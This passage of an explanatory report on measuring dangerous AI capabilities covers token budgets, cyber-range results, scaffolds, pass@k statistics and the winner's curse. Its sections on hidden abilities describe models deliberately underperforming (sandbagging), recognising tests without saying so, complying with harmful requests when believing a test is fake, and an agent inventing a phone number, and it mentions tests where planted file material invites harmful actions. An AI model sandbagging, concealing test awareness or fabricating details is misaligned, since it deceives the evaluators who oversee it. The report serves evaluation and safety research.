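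McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a token budget among several runs can raise or lower the chance of a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the largest budget among ten runs, instead of using it all in one, raised the average chance from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the chance fell for three of the newer models. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, ten short runs began to outperform one long run only when the total budget was in the millions of tokens, mostly near the largest budget tested. Two evaluators who use the same number of tokens can therefore get different results if they divide them differently among runs.

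Irregular suggests choosing the budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a token costs c on average, the cost per success with budget t is

c × E[min(T, t)] / F(t),

where E[min(T, t)] is the average number of tokens a run uses before it succeeds or reaches the limit. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for many successes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that are already on a hopeless path. AISI and Irregular found this dip in their own data, and AISI suggests it as a way to measure capability without overspending.

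The dip shows the limit at which successes are cheapest, but the success rate can keep rising beyond it. That limit suits an attacker who has many possible targets and can move on from a difficult one. A well-resourced group that wants to break into one particular network may be willing to go far beyond it. The cost is small in either case. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so 250 of them would cost about $2,500.

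### Plateaus and feedback

A flat curve can mean that the model has reached its limit, or that something else in the setup stops it from using more tokens. Checking why runs ended helps to tell these apart. When the model received feedback, 39% of its failed runs on Terminal-Bench had used up the token budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, only about 1% had, and nearly all the other failed runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

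A larger budget alone would not have helped those runs, but a scaffold that made the model try a different approach might have. McFadyen and colleagues used only one simple scaffold, so they describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

Ordinary tests of SWE-Bench Pro can understate what the model can do even when extra tokens add little. Both budgets compared in the table allow repeated submissions, but published evaluations that state a submission rule usually allow only one. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting raised the success rate by 14.4 percentage points over the first answer alone. An evaluation that allowed one submission would have missed those successes, even with a generous token budget.

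Some of the measured gains depend on feedback about whether an answer is correct, which an attacker may not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, feedback had no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded. Feedback is fairly realistic for many cyber tasks, since an attacker who tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works. It is less realistic for open-ended scientific advice, where nobody can check an answer immediately.

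The results without feedback also depend on the evaluators' knowledge of the right answer. A run counts as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

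### Budgets on the cyber ranges

AISI uses some of the largest token budgets on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing whole attacks. In April 2026, it gave models up to 100 million tokens per run on a 32-step range called The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Its average progress was still rising at 100 million tokens, so AISI expected it to do better with more.

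A later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few runs, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. The new version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, its average on The Last Ones levelled off before 100 million tokens, high but short of full completion, so more tokens alone would probably have added little under that setup.

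AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault interrupted a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

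GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped GPT-6.2 Astra at 50 million tokens, the limit on its hacking exercises, at most 6 of the 12 runs could have succeeded. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons. The median run used 29 times that many, so a test with that limit would probably have recorded only failures. The same model could therefore have scored anywhere from near zero to 100% under token limits that even a lone attacker could afford.

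AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, and notes that a larger budget, a better scaffold or human guidance could improve performance. A larger budget can't raise a success rate of 100%, but it might help on harder networks. However, the results are not a floor for the range as AISI designed it, because a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. A model that also had to break into those machines might have succeeded less often or needed more tokens.

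## What else can keep a model's abilities from showing?

A model can fail a dangerous-capability test even with plenty of tokens left because it lacks a tool, misunderstands the task, refuses or deliberately does badly. Researchers have measured some of these effects by changing one part of the setup, and others by hiding an ability and then trying to recover it. The measured losses range from almost none of the model's score to nearly all of it.

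### Project Naptime

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test conditions were unrealistically difficult. A model received the source code of a small program and had to reply with a single input that would exploit or crash it. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss.

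Their scaffold, Naptime, gave models a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and allowed them up to 16 steps per attempt. Software checked each proposed solution. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores on two groups of tests. A score of 1.00 means the model passed every test, and partial solutions earn partial credit.

| Tests | Attempts per test | Original prompt | Naptime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
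| Buffer overflow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Buffer overflow | 10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption | 10 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Memory corruption | 20 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, where the model had to write past the end of a block of memory, one attempt with Naptime scored more than three times as high as 20 attempts with the original prompt. The original prompt produced only partial solutions, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further attempts. More repetition would probably never have shown that GPT-4 Turbo could pass every test.

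The improvement on the memory corruption tests was much smaller than the headline rise from 0.24 to 0.76. GPT-4 Turbo's own published score was 0.16, and more reliable crash detection doubled that to 0.32 without any change to the prompt. Some of the programs also had an unintended, easy way to crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The table includes both corrections, which leave a substantial gain over 20 attempts but little gain in a single attempt. With one attempt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it. The scaffold requires a model to chain several tool calls correctly, which was hard for smaller models at the time.

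The wording of the prompt also mattered. The original buffer overflow prompt didn't tell the model that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence with that information raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72, with the same tools.

These effects are far larger than the few points that usually separate finished harnesses on ordinary work. But the comparisons measure different things, because Naptime gave tools to models that had none, whereas finished harnesses all provide the basic ones. Leaving out a debugger probably lowers a model's score more than using the second-best of two finished harnesses.

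### Refusals and inexperienced users

Safety training teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, so a test that counts refusals as failures partly measures willingness instead of ability. If the model in the 50-task example refused in a third of its runs and succeeded in 45% of the others, it would score 30%. Refusals alone could then account for the whole elicitation gap. Leaving out the refused runs would raise the score to 45%, but that figure reflects the model's ability only if it would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. The model may refuse the most dangerous tasks most often, and those may also be the hardest.

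Developers can test a version of the model without this training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes tests on such a "helpful-only" version. Anthropic used it for automated chemical and biological tests because the normal model tends to refuse them. Outside evaluators can do the same only if the developer gives them access.

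The people using a model can also keep its abilities from showing. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with help from a model, another group attempts it without, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Participants who don't know what to ask, or can't recognise a wrong answer, may get little from a capable model. The model may also give worse answers to people who seem inexperienced. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

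Suppose a quarter of the participants in a trial use the model well and gain 40 percentage points, while the rest gain nothing. The trial would report an average uplift of 10 points, and recruiting more people of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. The estimate would be right for novices using the model for the first time, but it could be 30 points too low for a skilled group or for the same novices after a month of practice.

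### Abilities hidden on purpose

Normally, nobody knows how much ability a test has missed. To make this measurable, Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained these "password-locked" models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers can enter the password to see what a model can do, then try to recover the same performance without it and measure how close they get.

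The researchers locked models on programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Fine-tuning on good example answers was usually very effective at recovering the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of it. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. Relying on weak examples is a particular problem when testing for abilities beyond those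 of human experts, because nobody could write good ones.

If evaluators can recognise good answers but not write them, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, researchers had the locked model generate 640 answers per round, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations. It worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because it produced hardly any correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning is therefore least reliable when correct answers are rarest, and repeated runs also reveal least in those cases.

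Later research made the hidden abilities harder to recover. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, used password-locked models and a second type based on circuit-breaking, which is training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen material. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several techniques on both types in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. "Base" and "instruct" are versions of the model Mistral before and after training to follow instructions.

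| Technique | Password-locked base | Password-locked instruct | Circuit-broken base | Circuit-broken instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
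| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

The last row is the paper's new technique, which targets attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for heads whose coordination with others weakened most when a model underperformed, and trained small adjustments to them.

No technique did best on all four models. Five solved examples worked well on the password-locked base model and poorly on the circuit-broken one, while full fine-tuning worked poorly on the first and well on the second. An evaluator who validated either technique on one of these models and then used it on the other could have missed about half of the second model's recoverable performance. Fine-tuning results also varied a lot between trials. On the password-locked base model, full fine-tuning averaged 28% over five trials, with a spread of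 17 points either way, so a single trial gives a poor estimate of what fine-tuning can recover.

The rankings of methods varied just as much between ordinary models that the researchers had only told to answer badly. On MMLU, five solved examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning all of Mistral-24B's parameters raised its accuracy to 68%.

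### When the evaluators don't know which abilities are hidden

The researchers in these experiments knew they had a locked model, but real evaluators don't know whether there is anything to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this more realistic situation at the UK AI Security Institute. A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a trigger was present, and a second team had to identify those two.

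The second team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It then classified one of the five models correctly, and the only model it recommended for deployment was one of the two sandbaggers. After another phase in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

Prompting was unreliable because it helped the ordinary models about as much as the sandbagging ones. Even irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, could raise an ordinary model's score. Training against refusals had no effect on the sandbaggers. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team ran out of time to try it on the second, but the researchers confirmed that result afterwards.

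Training on other tasks unlocked the model that underperformed broadly, but the model that underperformed only on hacking exercises needed a demonstration from those exercises. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that examples from a subject that wasn't locked weren't very effective. An evaluator who can't obtain a demonstration of the dangerous task, or who avoids training on it for safety reasons, may therefore miss an ability hidden only on that task.

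The game also produced evidence about elicitation gaps in models where nobody had hidden anything. An unaltered Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 10 points on a group of reasoning tasks after training on one demonstration. An evaluator who only prompted the model would have missed that gain. A demonstration of a programming task gave the same gain, which suggests that the training changed how the model answered rather than teaching it to reason. Another unaltered model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the stage of training with the largest improvement.

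### How planted abilities differ from natural ones

Experiments with planted abilities probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to be good at the tasks, so the hidden abilities may have been easier to elicit than natural ones would be. A password is also a simple condition, whereas a model's natural failures may depend on the context in complicated ways. When the models imitated a weaker model, they usually still gave a few correct answers for reinforcement learning to build on, but a real model might not produce any.

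The researchers tested one of these concerns with models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Some models learned the task first and then the password rule, while others learned both together from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Both groups eventually unlocked, which is somewhat reassuring, but the models had only 18 million parameters.

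Password-locked models represent only abilities that the right prompt could bring out. They do not show what a debugger or a larger token budget would add. Taylor and colleagues point out that natural sandbagging could be easier to notice than the planted kind if the model reasons about it in writing. It could also be harder to overcome if the model adapts to resist elicitation.

If a technique fails to recover a planted ability, evaluators have good reason to distrust it. Success is weaker evidence that the technique works, especially when there are only a few kinds of locked model to test it on. All the sandbagging models in the main auditing game came from a single Llama model, and the tests had clear right answers, unlike much of the work in a real attack.

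### Test recognition and sandbagging in 2026

To hide an ability on its own initiative, a model normally has to detect that it is being tested and then deliberately underperform. The evidence that models detect tests is much stronger than the evidence that they deliberately underperform.

According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. How well the model can tell tests from real use also depends on how often it mistakes real use for a test. But it identified evaluations far more often than it disclosed its awareness, so evaluators can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test.

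Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats this as an unsolved problem. Business Standard reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. The company also thinks a model could lower its performance to improve its chances of deployment, to reduce monitoring, or because a person told it to. Anthropic says it can't rule out these risks, but it isn't describing cases in which models hid dangerous abilities.

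Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Claude Mythos 5.1 and found none that would have affected the results. It sampled 500 transcripts of chemical and biological tests from the helpful-only version and 300 transcripts of cyber tests from Mythos 5.1. A grading model rated each transcript for signs of sandbagging on a ten-point scale, and none scored above 1. If the grader could recognise every case, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of sandbagging at about 1% of runs on the cyber tests and 0.6% on the chemical and biological tests.

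It is uncertain whether the grader could do that. In the auditing game, a team searched hard but found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of a model that imitated a weaker one. Anthropic's check is more informative about a model that decides during a test to underperform, since such a model would often reason about it in writing, though some of the relevant reasoning may not appear. Using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, Anthropic found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but never said so. It applied the tool to transcripts already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model, so the cases don't show how common this is.

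Some of the strongest concerns about test recognition are about alignment assessments, which examine how a model chooses to behave. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that test recognition might have weakened the results of its alignment assessment. A model that recognises such an assessment can simply behave well, whereas recognising a capability test does not make the result inaccurate if the model still tries its best.

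### Do these errors all lower the score?

Missing tools, weak prompts and refusals can only lower the evaluator's success rate relative to what an attacker who can get around them could achieve.

It is less clear whether other differences between the test and real use make estimates too low or too high. More elaborate elicitation isn't always better. Some models, for example, did worse with Naptime in a single attempt. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. In the auditing game, the password raised one sandbagger's score on hacking exercises by 13 points, but training on one demonstration would have raised it by about 35. The larger figure would be too high for an attacker who can't fine-tune the model, and it may partly reflect ordinary learning. On noughts and crosses, the same training brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always made the same moves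 and the models could copy one successful game.

Recognizing a test could also make a model look more dangerous in the results, if it agrees to a harmful request because it thinks no real harm can follow. Anthropic found cases in which a model complied even though it apparently believed that its environment was fake and that it was being tested on whether it would refuse. It is unknown why the model complied or whether it would have refused a real request.

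Most of the errors in this section hide ability, but no single correction would suit every test. With 20 attempts per test, Naptime added 80 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows but 23 on memory corruption, although both sets of tests concern flaws in small programs. One demonstration added 10 points to an unaltered model's score on some reasoning tasks. An evaluator who used any of these figures to correct a score on a biological test would be guessing.

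Even after a large improvement, the full gap between measured and actual ability is also unknown, because a better setup only raises the lower bound on what the model can do. In its pilot report on the risk from Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) cautioned that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of sabotage-related abilities. A sandbagger's performance with its password isn't an upper limit either, since fine-tuning took both sandbaggers in the auditing game beyond that level.

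Tests can also be too easy to show what a model can do. Once GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, they couldn't measure any further improvement. Anthropic reported a similar problem with an unreleased model in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability. Better elicitation can't separate two models that both score near the maximum, so evaluators would need harder tasks to compare them.

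## Should evaluators report the average run, the best setup or the chance of any success?

Which number evaluators should report depends on the threat. In the invented 50-task example, the model succeeds in 30% of runs. Under a plausible assumption about how the tasks differ, it would solve about 44% of them at least once in five attempts. The developer's 40% threshold falls between these two figures, so it is ambiguous unless the developer specifies which one it applies to.

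### Which threat each number describes

| Threat | Number to report |
| --- | --- |
| Routine use, where every run matters about equally | Average success rate under a typical setup |
| A skilled actor who can look for a better setup | Success rate of the best setup found, confirmed with new runs |
| An actor who can retry and recognise a success | Chance of at least one success in k runs (pass@k) |
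| An actor who can't afford a single failure | Chance that all k runs succeed |

The evaluator has to choose which measure to report before testing, because the choice affects how to run the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an evaluator who wants an upper bound may need to keep adjusting the prompt, while one who wants typical performance has to check that the results reflect real use. For some threats, the evaluator needs to combine measures. For example, a well-resourced attacker would probably find a good setup and then retry, so the relevant number is pass@k under that setup.

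Pass@k also assumes that the actor can tell which attempt worked. An attacker with five recipes, one of which is right, may need a laboratory to find out which. If they have to pick one at random, their chance of success is the average success rate, however many recipes the model writes.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these rules. It tests coding agents on 212 tasks in which the user's request, or material planted in the files, invites a harmful action. Each task also has a harmless version that requires similar skills, and every agent attempted each version four times. A risky task counts against the agent if any of the four runs causes harm, while the agent gets credit for a harmless task only if all four runs succeed.

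With the Claude Code harness, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 92.0% of the harmless versions of the tasks in all four runs. It caused harm in at least one of four runs on 20.9% of the matching risky versions. Its average rate of harm per run could be anywhere from 5.2%, if each affected task had one harmful run, to 20.9%, if all four were harmful, so the share of tasks with any harmful run can't replace the average.

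It can't replace a search for the worst setup either. GLM-5.3 scored 96.2% on competence with each of two harnesses, but caused harm on 28.4% of the risky tasks with one and 77.0% with the other.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

The standard estimator comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains. If c of n runs on a task succeed, the estimate is

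1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures.

The estimator is unbiased for independent runs, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof. Each set of k runs contains a success with probability pass@k, so the expected fraction of such sets that contain a success is also pass@k.

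Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 21 contain only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

Putting the measured 30% into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 83% instead. For a single task, this shortcut gives too low an estimate on average, because it effectively lets the same failed run be drawn more than once. If the true success rate were exactly 30%, the correct answer would be 83%, but the shortcut would average about 76% over many ten-run tests.

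An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. With two successes instead of three, the estimate for five attempts would have been 78%, and with one it would have been 50%. With three successes, the estimate for eight or more attempts is 100%, because any eight of the ten runs must include a success. No unbiased estimator exists when k is larger than n. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making at least two to four times as many runs as k. That advice is for averages over a whole benchmark. The estimate for a single task can be imprecise even with twice as many runs as k, as in this example.

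The chance that all k runs succeed has a similar estimator, C(c, k)/C(n, k). According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the shortcut p^k errs in the other direction here and overstates reliability, because chance variation in the measured rate p raises the average of p^k.

An attacker may also try several setups once each instead of repeating one. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success, calculated as 1 minus the product of the setups' failure rates. If three setups succeed on a task 0%, 20% and 60% of the time, trying each once gives a 1 − (1 × 0.8 × 0.4) = 68% chance of a success. Picking one of them at random and running it three times gives only 47%, because the attacker may be stuck with the setup that never works.

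### Why the pooled average overstates pass@k

For a suite of tasks, evaluators should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If they put the suite's average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, they assume that every task is equally hard. In real suites, extra attempts add little on tasks the model almost always or almost never solves.

The table uses the 50-task example, with an average of 30% and an intraclass correlation of 0.7. Its figures depend on the assumption that success probabilities follow a beta distribution across tasks.

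| Attempts per task | Pass@k from the pooled average | Average of the tasks' own pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 44% |
| 10 | 97% | 49% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 62% |

The pooled formula nearly doubles the estimate at five attempts. It always overestimates when success rates differ between tasks, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. A task with an above-average success rate therefore raises the average chance of any success by less than a task equally far below average lowers it.

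Under the same assumptions, the model would solve about 18% of the tasks in all five attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues observed a similar spread on programming tasks.

### Two opposite errors in the best of several setups

An evaluator who wants the reachable rate can try J setups and report the highest score. That score can be too low, because the attacker may have access to a better setup than any the evaluator tried. It can also be too high, because the setup with the highest score was probably also lucky, an effect known as the winner's curse.

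Suppose 20 setups all have a true success rate of 30%, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 5 points. The expected highest score is

30 + 5 × 1.87 = 39.3%,

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The multiplier is 1.03 for four setups. With 20, there is a 37% chance that the highest score reaches the developer's 40% threshold, even though no setup is better than any other.

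Setups usually do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard model in which the share of the lead due to luck is

error variance / (error variance + variance of the true rates).

If the true rates have a standard deviation of 8 points and the standard error is still 5, this share is 25/89, or 28%.

| | All 20 setups equally good | True rates vary by 8 points |
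| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner's measured score | 39% | 48% |
| Winner's true rate | 30% | 43% |
| True rate of the best setup tried | 30% | 45% |

The winner's true rate in the second column is slightly below the best setup's because the evaluator sometimes picks the wrong setup. The attacker's best setup might also be better than any of the 20. The upward and downward errors partly cancel, but they needn't be the same size, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on the winner's curse to compensate for weak elicitation.

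Only luck that differs between setups inflates the top-scoring setup's result. Repeated runs reduce the effect of that luck, so they are more useful here than for a single score, as in any comparison on the same tasks. In the 50-task example, if 20 setups had the same success rate on every task, the top score would be about 6.6 points too high with one run per task and 3.0 points too high with five.

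### How large the winner's curse is in practice

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher. They also tested the resulting instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. When the models selected rewrites using the same 16 questions each time, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those 16 questions than on the 600 held-out ones. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most rewrites made performance worse.

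An evaluator who spends weeks improving a prompt on a dozen cyber tasks is doing something similar, although a human expert's changes are probably better than a small model's.

Larger tests with less reuse show smaller effects. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, searched for good prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The winning prompts scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. This gap overstates the role of luck, because the reference averages over all the shortlisted prompts and gives one that scores ten points higher only about 10% more weight. In a better comparison, choosing and scoring prompts on the same questions gave results 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than choosing them on half of the questions and scoring them on the other half.

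The effect also appears on public leaderboards, where each entry is a model, often with its own scaffold. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that luck inflated the top score on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 points. For SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, they estimate 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 improvements in that benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than this.

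Developers can also exploit the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before launching Llama 4, and that developers with this kind of access could choose to publish only their best result. In a dangerous-capability test, a developer who wanted a model to look safe could report the lowest of several scores.

### Confirming the winner

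The simplest remedy is to choose the setup with one set of runs and estimate its success rate with another. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so in the example with 20 equal setups, the winner's expected score falls from 39% back to 30%.

New runs on the same tasks remove the luck of individual runs, but they don't show whether the evaluator has tailored the setup to those tasks, for instance by adding a hint that happens to help with several of them. Held-out tasks test for both luck and tailoring. In METR's (2024) example protocol, evaluators improve the setup on development tasks and then run the model on separate test tasks. If the model still fails at test time because of a real limitation, METR advises evaluators not to correct the failure. UK AISI's protocol also warns against letting information leak between the two sets. If the target is a single task, such as one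 simulated network, new runs are the only option.

In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the original and the final instruction on 64 unused questions removed the average overstatement of the improvement, but random error still left individual estimates off by about 6 points.

When new runs are too expensive, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the inflation in the winner's score statistically. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, rank the entries again and record how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. The estimated inflation is the average excess, scaled down to account for the larger size of the full test. In a check that used half of the tasks to rank the entries and the other half to score them, the correction reduced the average error at the top of the ranking from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

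The winner's curse affects only estimated rates. One genuine success still proves the capability, however many setups the evaluator tried.

### Forecasting the most effective request

A model may answer millions of requests after its release, while evaluators can test perhaps a thousand. The most effective wording among those millions will probably work better than the best one tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate how much better.

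For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful answer. In most experiments they calculate p directly from the model's word probabilities instead of counting successes, so they get a value even for answers that would almost never appear in testing, and sampling luck can't inflate the highest values.

Jones and colleagues then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, it implies that the upper tails of many different distributions have similar shapes. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rarity. They extend the line to forecast p for rarer requests. Along this line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

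Suppose the most effective request in 100 has a probability of 0.01%, and the most effective in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by 0.75 again, the probability is about 0.6% for the most effective request in 10,000 and 2% for the most effective in 100,000.

The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, using a model without safety training to write 100,000 requests for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual maximum. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders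 of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests did so in 72%.

The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. That assumption fails if an attacker learns from each refusal or finds a new way around safety training. The tests also extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand and covered only single answers, mostly one specific sentence for each substance. The method therefore suits forecasts about many ordinary users better than those about one determined expert. It can estimate how well the best of many similar prompts would work, but not how much a new tool or scaffold would add.

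### A few attempts with a lot of support

Evaluators can also look for the limit of a model's abilities by making very few attempts and giving each one as much support as possible. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for this approach on long tasks in real settings. They reason that evaluators need large samples to estimate average performance, but not to find out what a model can do under good conditions. Such tasks are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. In one of their examples, Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler.

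With only a few attempts, people can watch closely and step in when something unrelated to the capability gets in the way, such as a CAPTCHA. In a large automated suite, obstacles like this count as failures and lower the score.

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They first made two practice runs to find faults in the setup. In the main run, the agent succeeded with five human interventions. Four were needed because of Apple's rules or technical faults, and the fifth came after the agent lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had approved it.

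Unlike a success rate, the logs also showed that when a form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking.

This approach gives imprecise estimates of success rates. One success in one attempt rules out, at 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%, so the agent might publish an app nearly every time or one time in ten. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that differences between runs can exceed differences between agents, so these tests can't reliably rank models. Other teams may also be unable to reproduce a result, especially if the task involves live websites that change.

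A single failure is even harder to interpret, because it is compatible with almost any success rate. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the cost alongside the best result and, where feasible, pass@k for a large k or the success rate per dollar. For many long tasks, estimating either measure would require more attempts than anyone can afford.

Human help also affects which threat the result describes. Some help is realistic if the concern is a person using a model to cause harm, because an attacker would step in too. But every intervention makes the result less relevant to the threat of a model acting on its own. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to record when, why and how people intervened. Someone still has to judge which obstacles were incidental and which the model should have overcome by itself.

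## When do tests overstate a dangerous capability?

A test overstates a dangerous capability when the model passes in a way that wouldn't work in a real attack. The model may exploit a flaw in the scoring or already know the answer. The evaluators may also give it help an attacker would lack, or leave out obstacles an attacker would face. New runs correct the inflation from picking the luckiest of several setups, but not these errors.

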